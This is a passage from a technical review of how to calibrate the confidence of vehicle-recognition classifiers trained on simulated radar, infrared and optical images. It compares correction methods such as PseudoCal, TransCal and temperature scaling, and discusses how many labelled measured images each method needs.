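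The assumption fails for confident errors. In an earlier example, a toolbox on a T-72 made a classifier 95% confident that the tank was a BMP-2. Most of the toolbox's reflection would remain in a blended image, so the classifier would probably predict "BMP-2" again. PseudoCal would count that prediction as correct because its label for the blend would also be "BMP-2". Many errors like this would make the temperature too low.

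The mixing ratio also matters, because a ratio closer to 0.5 produces more errors than one closer to 1. Hu and colleagues found that ratios between 0.6 and 0.7 worked best, but they needed labels for the test images to find this. A developer with unlabelled images of another kind would have to assume that 0.65 still works.

PseudoCal can improve calibration even when most predictions are wrong, but it helps less when accuracy is very low. On sketches, it cut the ECE of a classifier with 34.3% accuracy from 34.7 to 8.4 points. For another classifier with 22.3% accuracy, it only cut ECE from 58.9 to 47.8 points. It can also worsen calibration that is already good. In one test on office objects, it raised ECE from 4.6 to 6.6 points.

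### Results on rendered objects and photographs

VisDA is the main test of these methods on a shift from simulated to real images. It has 152,000 rendered images of 3D models in 12 classes, such as cars and aeroplanes, and 55,000 real photographs of the same classes. The published comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and use image classifiers of that period. The figures here come from the 2023 version of the paper by Hu and colleagues, who published the final version in 2024 as *Pseudo-Calibration*.

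Hu and colleagues and Salvador and colleagues each tested six adapted classifiers. The table gives the average ECE on photographs, in percentage points.

| Correction | Hu and colleagues | Salvador and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.15 | 22.81 |
| Temperature fitted on simulated images | 12.72 | 23.04 |
| CPCS | 13.84 | 22.35 |
| TransCal | 7.23 | 27.23 |
| SAC | not tested | 17.21 |
| STS | not tested | 14.06 |
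| PseudoCal | 4.46 | not tested |

PseudoCal's best result was with a classifier called MCC, whose training discourages it from splitting its probability between classes on the unlabelled images. MCC's ECE was 17.42 points without correction and 1.20 with PseudoCal. A temperature fitted with real labels gave 1.12, only 0.08 points lower.

STS did better than SAC for five of the six classifiers in Salvador and colleagues' test, even though STS does not use the photographs. Matching the average confidence on the photographs therefore did not help. Neither method improved the calibration of their version of MCC much, and its ECE stayed above 22 points.

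Hu and colleagues also tested PseudoCal on two networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Both were trained on rendered scenes without any adaptation, so they are closer to a target classifier trained only on simulated images. On real scenes, PseudoCal cut the first network's ECE from 23.1 to 16.0 points, while a temperature fitted on rendered scenes cut it to 19.2. PseudoCal cut the second network's ECE from 7.9 to 5.7 points, but the temperature fitted on rendered scenes cut it further, to 4.6.

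### Why the results for TransCal disagree

TransCal more than halved the average ECE on VisDA in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but raised ECE for all six classifiers in Salvador and colleagues' experiments. Three adaptation methods appear in both papers: CDAN, MCC and SAFN, which adjusts the size of the network's features.

| Adaptation method | Paper | No correction | Simulated temperature | TransCal |
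|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | Hu | 15.9 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| CDAN | Salvador | 18.4 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| SAFN | Hu | 18.5 | 14.4 | 8.2 |
| SAFN | Salvador | 22.9 | 19.6 | 29.7 |
| MCC | Hu | 17.4 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| MCC | Salvador | 23.6 | 24.0 | 24.8 |

The difference between 4.1 and 22.8 points is unlikely to come from how the papers measure ECE. Salvador and colleagues use confidence groups with equal numbers of images, whereas Hu and colleagues use the standard formula. But if a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, regardless of how the images are grouped.

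Salvador and colleagues also measured ECE on photographs they had kept out of the adaptation, which is a harder test and may account for part of the difference. But they split the photographs into two halves of more than 25,000 each, and halves that large should be very similar.

A more likely cause is that the classifiers differed. Hu and colleagues trained theirs with each adaptation method's official code, while Salvador and colleagues used a shared software library. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses no weights, lowered ECE for CDAN and MCC in Hu and colleagues' experiments but raised it in Salvador and colleagues'. So the two versions of each classifier must have behaved differently on rendered images, or the calibration sets must have differed. TransCal starts from the same rendered images, so this difference would affect it too.

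TransCal's results also vary from run to run. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on VisDA, it cut the ECE of one classifier from 25.7 to 7.8 points and of another, MDD, from 30.5 to 16.1. Simpler versions of TransCal left MDD with an average ECE of about 16 points over ten runs, with a spread of roughly 3 to 6 points. TransCal raised the ECE of Salvador and colleagues' version of MDD from 23.3 to 25.9 points.

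The two papers agree more closely outside VisDA. Both found that TransCal lowered CDAN's average ECE from about 14 points to 11 on images of everyday objects in four styles. But Hu and colleagues also found that TransCal raised the average ECE over six classifiers from 12.6 to 17.7 points on a larger collection of photographs, paintings and drawings.

Together, the results suggest that TransCal sometimes works very well and sometimes makes calibration worse, depending on details of the classifier's training. A developer without labels couldn't tell which had happened. As a partial check, the developer could fit a temperature with several of these methods. If the temperatures differ widely, at least some are wrong, but agreement doesn't prove they are right.

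### Expectation Consistency Loss

Expectation Consistency Loss, from Dong and colleagues in 2026, trains the classifier towards the condition they proved for covariate shift, rather than correcting its confidence afterwards. Under this condition, simulated and measured images at each confidence level should have the same average chance of being classified correctly.

The method adds a second output to the network, which estimates the chance $\hat{r}(x)$ that the classifier's answer is right. This output learns from labelled simulated images. During training, the method sorts simulated and measured images into confidence groups and compares the average of $\hat{r}(x)$ in each:

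$$L = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\,\bar{r}_j^{\text{ simulated}} - \bar{r}_j^{\text{ measured}}\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of measured images in group $j$ and $n$ is the total number. Training minimises this loss together with the ordinary classification loss. Each training step uses too few images for reliable group averages, so the method keeps running estimates of these averages.

In the example of side and head-on views, the loss would reflect the 8-point gap between 90% on simulated images and 82% on measured ones. The network could reduce it by giving head-on views a lower confidence than side views, which a single temperature can't do.

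Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digit images, two of handwriting and one of house numbers in photographs. In each test, a network was trained on two collections and then classified the third. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the test on house numbers, where the shift was largest.

| Network | No correction | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation Consistency Loss | Real labels |
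|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 59.4 | 48.2 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

The new method had the lowest ECE of the methods that use no real labels, and it changed accuracy by only about 1 or 2 points. But its ECE was still 21 to 38 points, which is far too high for anyone to rely on the confidence. On the handwritten collections, where the shift was smaller, its ECE was 5 to 9 points, about the same as PseudoCal's.

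The weak point is $\hat{r}(x)$, which the network learns from simulated labels and then applies to measured images. If the network relies on a false cue, it may also estimate a high chance of being right whenever that cue is present. The two averages would then match even though the classifier was badly overconfident. The method also assumes that the relation between image and label is the same for simulated and measured images, so it doesn't cover errors in a 3D model that link a reflection to the wrong vehicle.

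*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of adapting object detectors to new kinds of image, reports that no standard method adapts a detector for accuracy and calibration together. It also notes that adaptation often uses confidence to choose which predicted labels to train on, so poor calibration can damage the training. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for networks that label every pixel. It trains a small network to choose a temperature for each pixel and reports better calibration on several standard tests.

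### Making simulated calibration images look real

Chenni and colleagues take a more direct approach in their spacecraft study. They use unlabelled real images to change the appearance of labelled simulated ones, then calibrate on the altered images.

The image translation network CycleGAN learned from simulated images and unlabelled real ones to turn either kind into the other, without needing matched pairs. To preserve the content, its training requires that translating an image there and back return the original. The translated simulated images had the sensor noise, glare and dark surfaces of the real ones, while the spacecraft's outline stayed in place. Its position and orientation were therefore unchanged, and the original labels still applied.

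The remaining steps are split conformal prediction. For each translated image, they multiplied the distance between each of the 11 predicted points and its true position by the network's confidence in that point, and used the largest result as the image's score. They set the cut-off for a given coverage, such as 90%, from these scores instead of scores on the original simulated images. They did not change the pose network.

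| Target coverage | Diffuse light, before | Diffuse light, after | Direct lamp, before | Direct lamp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

Coverage rose above the target at every level except 95%, where it fell slightly short. At the 80% target, silent failures (normal-looking regions that miss the true pose) fell from more than 40% of the images to 2.2% in diffuse light and 2.6% under the lamp. A second translation network, DUNIT, gave nearly the same coverage, so the result doesn't depend on CycleGAN alone.

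The correction is still not accurate. Actual coverage in diffuse light stayed between 92% and 95% whether the target was 70% or 95%, so the user can't control coverage by setting the target. The larger regions are also less precise. In example images at the 90% target, the typical disk around a point grew from a radius of about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The single best estimate of the pose, which the method computes from these disks, also became less accurate, though at the 70% target it was about as accurate as before translation.

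Chenni and colleagues give a limit on how far coverage can fall. If $P$ is the distribution of scores on translated images and $Q$ the distribution on real ones, then

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P, Q)$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. With a target of 90% and a distance of 0.15, coverage is at least 75%. The translated images don't have to look perfectly real, as long as the network makes similar errors on them. But nobody can measure the distance without labelled real images, so the formula gives no guarantee in practice.

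The test was also favourable because the translation networks were trained on the same real images used in the test, though without their labels. A spacecraft operator would have to train them before the mission on other images, perhaps of a mockup on the ground.

### Radar and infrared targets

These papers test their methods on photographs, drawings, digits, street scenes, product reviews and the spacecraft mockup, but not on radar or infrared images. How well the methods would work on a target classifier depends on whether their assumptions hold for its images.

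Translating a spacecraft image leaves its pose label correct as long as the outline stays in place, but translating a radar image can make its label wrong even then. A vehicle's type can depend on a few bright points, and a translation network that moves or removes one could make an image labelled "T-72" look like a T-62. CycleGAN requires an image translated to the other domain and back to match the original, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out. A developer could at least check whether the brightest points stay where they were.

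A blend of two radar images has two sets of bright points and smoother speckle than either original, so the classifier might make more errors on it than on blended photographs at the same mixing ratio. PseudoCal's temperature would then be too high. SAC and STS are easier to adapt to radar because a developer can replace pixelation with changes such as coarser resolution, stronger noise or different ground, but these changes don't imitate errors in the 3D models.

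The mix of vehicles is a further difficulty, because an unlabelled collection from one site may contain only three of the ten types that the classifier knows. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case, using unlabelled images of everyday objects with some classes missing. PseudoCal cut the average ECE from 14.8 to 6.2 points. Ordinary temperature scaling cut it to 11.1 and TransCal to 11.9, while CPCS raised it to 19.2.

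The same collection may also include vehicles that the classifier was not trained to recognise. PseudoCal would label each of them as a known vehicle and use its image in the blends, and SAC would include their confidence in its average. Hu and colleagues warn that PseudoCal may not suit this case. Removing such vehicles beforehand would require someone to identify them, and these methods are meant to avoid that labelling.

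## Adding measured images to the training set

A developer who has some labelled measured images doesn't need the assumptions behind those methods. Developers usually train on the images, because even a few can raise accuracy sharply. Researchers have studied the effect on confidence much less.

### Accuracy with a few measured radar images

The usual reference point is an experiment Inkawhich and colleagues ran on SAMPLE in 2021. They varied the measured fraction of the training set, K, and tested a default network on measured images. With simulated images alone (K = 0), accuracy was about 50%. It was about 85% at K = 0.05 (about 40 of the 806 training images) and above 90% at K = 0.1 (about 80 images) and above.

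The 35-point gain from adding forty measured images, about four per vehicle type, would probably be smaller if the test used different vehicles. SAMPLE has just one vehicle of each type, so the forty images show the same vehicles as the test images, from an elevation one to three degrees lower. Similarly, the networks trained on a single measured T-72 did much worse on other T-72s.

The gain from adding measured images also depends on how well the network does without them. The default network did badly when trained on simulated images alone, but better training can recover most of the loss without any measured images.

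### Better training on simulated images alone

Inkawhich and colleagues used no measured images in training (K = 0) and tried added noise, dropout, label smoothing and adversarial training, separately and in combination. The best single configuration reached 91.87% accuracy, about the same as the default network trained with 80 measured images. An ensemble of several networks reached about 95%.

The researchers trained each configuration 100 times, because random starting weights and the random order of the images change the result. Averaging the runs removes most of that variation, but not the uncertainty from having only 539 test images. The 95% margin on an accuracy of 91.87% is still about ±2.3 points. They also chose their settings by performance on the test images, so this figure probably overestimates accuracy on new images.

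Kreucher, in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, used the same division of SAMPLE and also trained each network 100 times on simulated images alone. The study compares more than thirty networks, most designed for photographs, and six ways of preparing the pixels. Radar pixel values span four or five powers of ten. Just scaling them to between 0 and 1, as is common with photographs, lets a few very bright pixels dominate the training. Keeping only the 400 brightest pixels and rounding them to six levels generally gave higher accuracy.

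This preparation may also affect confidence. If a few bright pixels largely determine a class score, one misleading reflection, like the one from the toolbox in the earlier example, can raise that score greatly.

### How accuracy limits overconfidence

An accuracy figure doesn't measure calibration, but it does limit how overconfident a classifier can be. Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so

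$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Applied to the default network on SAMPLE, this gives the following limits.

| K | Measured training images | Accuracy | Limit on average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 50% | about 50 points |
| 0.05 | about 40 | about 85% | about 15 points |
| 0.1 | about 80 | above 90% | under 10 points |

The overall error rate also limits how much the overconfident groups can add to ECE. In each group, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the group's error rate, and these error rates, weighted by group size, add up to the overall error rate. Adding 40 measured images to the training set therefore rules out the worst cases of overconfidence on this test, however it changes the confidence scores.

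When accuracy is high, underconfidence can be much larger than overconfidence. With ten classes, the top class always gets a probability of at least 10%, so a classifier with 95% accuracy could in principle be underconfident by up to 85 points.

The limit also applies only to the average over all images. When Camus and colleagues trained on images from two simulators, accuracy was 88% overall but 76% on the T-72, so average overconfidence could be at most 12 points across all vehicles but up to 24 points on T-72s. Counting the T-72 and T-62 as one class, "main battle tank", would raise overall accuracy to 92%, so a system that reported this broader class could be overconfident by at most 8 points on average.

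Within these limits, a gain in accuracy can shrink the calibration gap or widen it. Suppose a classifier is right on 50% of measured images with an average confidence of 90%. If adding measured images to its training set raises its accuracy to 85% and its confidence to 95%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. But if another classifier starts at 85% accuracy and 88% confidence, and these rise to 91% and 99%, the gap grows from 3 points to 8.

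The second case is plausible when a network is trained repeatedly on a few measured images, because training keeps raising its confidence even after it classifies them all correctly. Other measured images have the same speckle and background, so the network may become more confident on them too, without being right as often.

### Label smoothing, mixup and ensembles

Some of the techniques that raise accuracy also change confidence directly. Label smoothing does so by changing the probabilities that the network learns to output. With $C$ classes and a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the target for the true class is

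$$1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{C}$$

and the target for every other class is $\varepsilon/C$. With ten vehicles and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the targets are 91% and 1%. The loss on a training image is smallest when the network outputs exactly these values, which happens when the true class's raw score is about 4.5 higher than the others. Without smoothing, the network can always lower the loss by increasing this lead.

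Confidence on new images therefore tends to stay near or below 91%, although it can go higher. Whether this helps depends on accuracy. Suppose a network's average confidence is 90% on both simulated and measured images, but it is right on 99% of the simulated images and 70% of the measured ones. It is then underconfident by 9 points on the simulated images and overconfident by 20 points on the measured ones. Without smoothing, its average confidence on the measured images might have been 98%, making the gap 28 points.

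Fitting a temperature on simulated images could undo this benefit. The classifier is underconfident on those images, so the fitted temperature would raise its confidence on them, and on the measured images too.

Label smoothing can also make a network look calibrated by coincidence. If accuracy on the measured images were 92%, an average confidence of 90% would nearly match it, but only because the developer had chosen $\varepsilon = 0.1$. On a harder set of images, accuracy could fall while confidence stayed close to 90%.

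Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The proportion $\lambda$ varies at random from pair to pair. If 70% of a blend comes from a T-72 and 30% from a T-62, the network learns to output 70% and 30%. (PseudoCal also blends images, but only after training.) Mixup discourages extreme confidence on images that lie between two classes. It is less likely to help with a T-72 whose toolbox reflects exactly like part of a BMP-2, because that reflection appears at full strength, whereas blending would weaken it.

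An ensemble usually averages the probabilities from its $N$ networks. Its confidence can't be higher than the average confidence of its members:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_k^{(n)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k p_k^{(n)}$$

An ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its networks only when some class is a top choice of every network. Suppose three of five networks give 95% to the T-72 and 5% to the T-62, while the other two give the reverse. Each network has 95% confidence, but averaging their probabilities gives the ensemble only 59% confidence in the T-72.

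Ensemble averaging usually raises accuracy and lowers confidence, so it reduces overconfidence but can worsen underconfidence. For example, members with 92% accuracy and 92% confidence could form an ensemble with 95% accuracy and 88% confidence, which is underconfident by 7 points.

Averaging doesn't help when all the networks make the same mistake. Networks trained on the same simulated images can all learn the same false cue from a 3D model and then predict the same wrong vehicle with high confidence. In the 2026 Salsa study, Camus and colleagues improved only from 86.5% to 87% by averaging five networks. This suggests that the networks shared many errors, in which case averaging would have lowered confidence on those errors only a little. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* proposes large ensembles as a substitute for measured data, but an ensemble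 can't supply information that is missing from all of its training images. It also multiplies the computing needed to classify each image, which *Soft Segmented Randomization* counts as a drawback.

### Training on simulated radar images first

A developer can train a classifier on simulated images first and then continue on measured ones, instead of mixing the two. In *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning*, Raeker, Hill and colleagues tested this form of transfer learning with different amounts of measured data.

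One experiment used a network trained on SAMPLE's simulated images and then on about 45 measured images from MSTAR, covering the five vehicle types that the datasets share. The table gives the network's accuracy on MSTAR's measured images at 15 degrees elevation and the limit that this accuracy places on average overconfidence.

| Training images | Accuracy | Limit on average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
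| Simulated only | 64.4% | 35.6 points |
| About 45 measured only | 77.2% | 22.8 points |
| Simulated, then about 45 measured | 90.6% | 9.4 points |

Training on both simulated and measured images beat training on either alone by more than 13 points. In a second experiment with all ten MSTAR vehicles, Raeker and colleagues simulated their own images at the test elevation. Training on these and then on 10% of the measured training images worked as well as training on 20% of the measured images alone, so simulation halved the number of measured images needed. The benefit shrank with more measured data.

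Conditions were favourable in both experiments. Raeker and colleagues note that the measured training and test images came from the same collection and show the same physical vehicles. The first experiment also covered only about 70 degrees of azimuth, so its 90.6% can't be compared directly with the 88% that Camus and colleagues reached without measured training images on ten vehicles seen from all sides.

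The network learned about particular vehicles from the simulated images, as well as about radar images in general. Training on simulated images first gave only a modest improvement when they showed five vehicle types and the measured images showed five others. A developer who needs a classifier to recognise a new tank therefore gains most from simulating that tank.

Raeker and colleagues also tried freezing the network's early layers, so that training on the measured images changed only the later ones. This helped slightly when they used 5% to 10% of the measured training images. With more, training the whole network worked better.

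The order of training may affect confidence. The second stage trained the network only on measured images, for more than 200 passes, which could have pushed its confidence on each one close to 100%. The network may also have lost some of what it learned from the simulated images. If so, a temperature fitted afterwards on held-out simulated images would correct confidence errors that occur on those images but not on measured ones.

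### Optical images of military vehicles

Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, trained detectors to find and name 15 types of military vehicle in ordinary photographs. They rendered 12,000 simulated images, 800 per type, and collected 959 real photographs from the Internet. They used up to 24 photographs per type for training and 449 for testing.

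The study compared two detectors. Mask R-CNN had first been trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Grounding DINO on a much wider range of images and text. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming vehicles. This version of the score counts roughly placed boxes as correct.

| Real photographs per type | Mask R-CNN, real only | Mask R-CNN, with simulated | Grounding DINO, real only | Grounding DINO, with simulated |
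|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41.1 | – | 37.4 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 70.1 | 26.3 | 56.6 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 84.6 |
| 24 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 94.7 |

Adding two photographs per type to the simulated training images raised Mask R-CNN's score from 41.1 to 70.1. The simulated images improved the score by 31.8 points over training on two photographs per type alone, but by only 2.6 points over training on 24 per type.

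The variety of the simulated images mattered most when real photographs were scarce. Heslinga and colleagues made a second, less varied simulated set of the same size, with 4 backgrounds instead of 100, one texture for all vehicles and 4 viewing directions. With two real photographs per vehicle type, Mask R-CNN scored 54.1 with this set and 70.1 with the more varied one. With 24 photographs per type, it scored 87.2 and 89.4. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) cites earlier work in which both the realism and the variety of simulated images affected performance.

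The average score hides poor results on some vehicles. With two photographs per type and no simulated images, Mask R-CNN identified 3% of the Leopard tanks. Adding simulated images raised this to 26%, still far too low for practical use. Heslinga and colleagues repeated the experiment with different pairs of photographs and found that the detector was biased towards different vehicles each time. A confidence correction fitted for one of these detectors might therefore not suit another.

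Unlike accuracy, these scores don't limit how overconfident a detector can be. Average precision is calculated by ranking the detections of each vehicle type by confidence and checking how many near the top are right. Halving every confidence value would leave the ranking, and therefore the average precision, unchanged. A detector with a score of 94.7 could be well calibrated or badly overconfident.

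The experiment also shows that the measured fraction, K, can be calculated by number of images or by weight in training, with very different results. With two photographs per type, real images were 30 of 12,030 different images, so K was 0.0025 by number. But Heslinga and colleagues filled half of every training batch with real images, so K was 0.5 by weight. Each photograph therefore appeared 400 times per pass, or about 12,000 times over Mask R-CNN's 30 passes, with random changes in colour, cropping and scale. Each simulated image appeared about 30 times. Calibration could depend on both values of K, because the number of different photographs limits what the network can learn about real vehicles, and repeating them tends to make it certain about those few. A study of K should report both values.

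Heslinga and colleagues mixed simulated and measured images because this worked better in preliminary tests than training on simulated images first. Raeker and colleagues compared transfer learning with training on either source alone but didn't test mixing, so it is unclear whether mixing or transfer learning works better for radar.

Extra artificial images can also do harm. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Data Augmentation and Adaptation* (2019) trained 28 vehicle detectors for aerial images, using four amounts of real data and seven proportions of images made by a generator network, up to three for every real one. The generated images consistently helped when real data were scarce, but lowered performance when added to the two largest real sets. Heslinga and colleagues saw no such harm, perhaps because they had at most 24 real photographs per type.

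### Using measured images to correct the simulator

Measured images can also improve a classifier without being part of its training set. In *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems*, d’Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three simulated infrared datasets and tested them on 40,000 real infrared images of tanks, armoured cars and trucks.

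The first dataset used basic 3D models with uniform hot spots. The second used better models and a calculation of how heat spreads across each surface. The third had the same scenes and vehicles, but its heat patterns were corrected using real infrared images and temperatures measured on real vehicles.

Their own network identified vehicles 6.2% better after training on the second dataset than on the first, and 14.7% better after training on the third. They report these relative gains but not the accuracies. The second dataset also added two truck types, so its gain may not come from better physics alone. Comparing the second and third datasets is cleaner because only the heat patterns changed. All six classifiers they tested identified vehicles better after training on the third dataset than on the second, though one improved by only about one percentage point.

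Camus and colleagues argue that measured radar images are more useful for checking the classifier and adjusting the simulation, such as the vehicle's size or the position of its equipment, than for training. They didn't test this by training on measured images, and Raeker and colleagues' results show that doing so can help a great deal. But correcting a 3D model has an advantage when there are very few images, because adding a winch that one photograph shows is missing can improve the simulated images from every angle, whereas a measured image used for training shows the winch from only one.

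Correcting the simulator could help calibration too, because it makes the held-out simulated images more realistic along with the training images. A temperature fitted on those held-out images should then suit the real sensor better. Adding measured images to the training set doesn't make the held-out simulated images more realistic, and the developer can't calibrate on the added images because the network has already learned their labels.

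*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) uses maps of the image regions that most affect a detector's output to choose which parts of 3D vehicle models to change in a game engine. In principle, such maps could reveal a false cue before it makes a classifier confidently wrong.

### Calibration at different measured fractions

No study of military targets appears to report how expected calibration error (ECE) changes with the amount of measured data in the training set. Raeker et al. and Heslinga et al. both tested several amounts, but neither group measured calibration.

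The nearest evidence from ordinary photographs is indirect. Besides the poor calibration described earlier, Singh and colleagues found that classifiers trained directly on generated images were more easily misled by noise than those trained on photographs. They report that a mixture of the two gave the best robustness. This doesn't show that ECE falls steadily as the share of real images rises, because robustness to noise is different from calibration.

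Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, varied the share of artificial data and measured ECE, but in language models trained partly on their own output. They report that ECE rose before accuracy fell, which would make calibration an early warning. This is weak evidence about target classifiers. Artificial text never made up more than half of the training data, so the equivalent of K never fell below 0.5, far above the range that matters when measured images are scarce. They also report that the warning came two to three rounds of training before accuracy fell, although their experiments ran for at most three rounds.

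SAMPLE would be enough for a first direct test. A researcher could train the same network at K = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and higher, with and without label smoothing and ensembles, and keep the probabilities for every measured test image. The researcher could then report average confidence, ECE and a measure of how well the network rejects unknown vehicles alongside each accuracy. The 100 runs behind each accuracy figure in the original SAMPLE experiments already produced such probabilities, so measuring calibration would have required no extra training.

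## Recalibrating on a small labelled measured sample

Labelled measured images can be used to train the network, fit a confidence correction or test the result. A developer with plenty of them can do all three. On VisDA, a temperature fitted with real labels reduced one classifier's ECE to about 1 point. With only a few dozen or a few hundred images, each one used for one purpose is unavailable for the other two.

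The Air Force Research Laboratory has worked on this problem for radar. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) start from transfer learning and use only a small amount of measured data for both training and calibration. According to the abstract, they calibrate confidence both when every test vehicle is of a known type and when some are not, then use the calibrated confidences to build prediction sets with an error rate that the user chooses. They also gave a related talk in 2023, *Predicting calibrated confidence intervals for open set SAR target classification*. Experiments on other kinds of data indicate roughly how many labels such corrections need.

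### Why each image can have only one use

If a developer trains a network on 40 measured images and then fits a temperature on the same 40, the network will probably get all of them right because it has already learned their labels. The fitted temperature then falls towards zero, as it does when a classifier's own predictions serve as labels. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025), a study of software faults, gives the milder warning that calibrating on training data makes calibration look better than it is.

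Calibrating and testing on the same images is just as misleading. An isotonic curve fitted to the confidence of the chosen class replaces the confidences in each step with the classifier's accuracy on the images in that step. Its ECE on those images is therefore exactly zero, however badly it does on new ones. Temperature scaling overfits less, but its ECE on its calibration images still underestimates its ECE on new images.

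A measured image can be used for both training and calibration if its calibration scores come from a network that did not train on it. A developer with 100 measured images could divide them into five groups of 20, train a network on the simulated images and four of the groups, and record its scores on the fifth. Repeating this for each group gives scores for all 100 images. The developer then fits the temperature on those scores and trains the final network on all 100 images.

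*Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this that repeats the random division many times. This version improved calibration in many cases where holding out a separate calibration set failed. The largest gains were with random forests and naive Bayes, and the only neural network tested had one hidden layer of at most nine units, so this is weak evidence about image networks. The five temporary networks would also be trained on fewer measured images than the final one. If that makes them less accurate, the temperature may be slightly too high. All images of one vehicle still have to stay in the same group, which is impossible if the sample has only one vehicle of each type.

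### Dividing a few hundred images

The first few dozen measured images are usually more useful for training than for recalibration. On SAMPLE, training on about 40 of them raised the default network's accuracy from about 50% to about 85%. Fitting a temperature on those 40 instead might have made the network's confidence match its 50% accuracy, but a classifier with low confidence on most vehicles sends most of them to the analyst.

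The gain from adding training images shrinks quickly, but a precise test still needs many images. By the margin formula given earlier, measuring an accuracy of 70% to within ±5 points takes about 320 independent labels. A developer who has 300 labelled images and uses 80 for training and 50 to fit a temperature has 170 left for testing, which gives a margin of about ±7 points.

A developer may be able to fit a useful correction with far fewer labels than it takes to show that the correction worked. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tested how many labels it takes to tell which of two language models is better calibrated. For each pair of models, it drew 1,000 random samples of the test data at each size, and increased the size until the same model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of the samples. It reports needing about 750 labels.

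### How many labels each correction needs

Corrections differ in how many parameters they fit to the calibration set. Temperature scaling fits one. Platt scaling, applied one class at a time, fits a scale and a shift for each class, or 20 parameters for ten vehicle types. Matrix scaling, which lets every class score affect every other, fits $C^2 + C$ parameters for $C$ classes, or 110 for ten types. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that matrix scaling typically overfits unless the calibration set is large. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose number of steps depends on the data, so it has no fixed number of parameters.

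Even a single fitted temperature is subject to sampling error from the labels used to fit it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the top score leads all the others by the same margin on every image. The fitted temperature then makes confidence equal to the accuracy measured on the calibration set. With 50 labels and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 points, and so does the corrected confidence. That is a great improvement if the classifier was overconfident by 30 points, but if it was overconfident by only 4, the correction could easily make the confidence less accurate.

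In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared corrections at different sample sizes on Laya, a network that reads a text and picks an answer from a list. They sorted 1,065 machine-written questions into four groups by type and number of options, then averaged the groups' ECE. The average was 14.3 points without correction. Fitting a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 7.3 points, or to 8.9 with only ten labels per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 labels per group to do comparably well, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the fixed band it falls in) about 40, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling did best.

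On the same data, a single temperature for all four groups raised ECE over all the questions from 7.3 points to 17.3, and more labels wouldn't have helped. One group was overconfident by 22 points and a larger one was underconfident by 5. These errors partly cancelled, which made the ECE before correction lower.

Different vehicle types could also need opposite corrections to their confidence. A developer could fit a separate temperature for each type the classifier predicts, without changing which class it chooses. If images of vehicles behave like Laya's questions, ten vehicle types would need ten labels each, or 100 in total. Labels for the types that the classifier rarely predicts would take longest to collect.

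An experiment on small photographs shows the same trade-off with larger samples. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) fitted three corrections on 5,000 images and on random subsets of them, and tested every fit on another 5,000. Two of the corrections are two-dimensional, so fitting them involves more estimation than fitting a temperature.

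| Correction | ECE with 5,000 calibration images | ECE with 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| MEC (two-dimensional) | 1.0 points | 3.5 points |
| AR-CondCal (two-dimensional) | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

The methods performed almost equally well with 5,000 images, but temperature scaling was clearly better with 250. This result comes from one network on one image collection, so a target classifier might need fewer labels or more. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes only about five errors on 100 images, and the temperature depends heavily on them. A less accurate classifier provides more errors for fitting the temperature.

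The usual advice for isotonic regression is to use at least 1,000 to 2,000 calibration cases, a range Alasalmi and colleagues also give. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), one source of such advice, varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases on eight problems. Platt scaling gave a lower squared error than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases, and both corrections helped even with very small sets.

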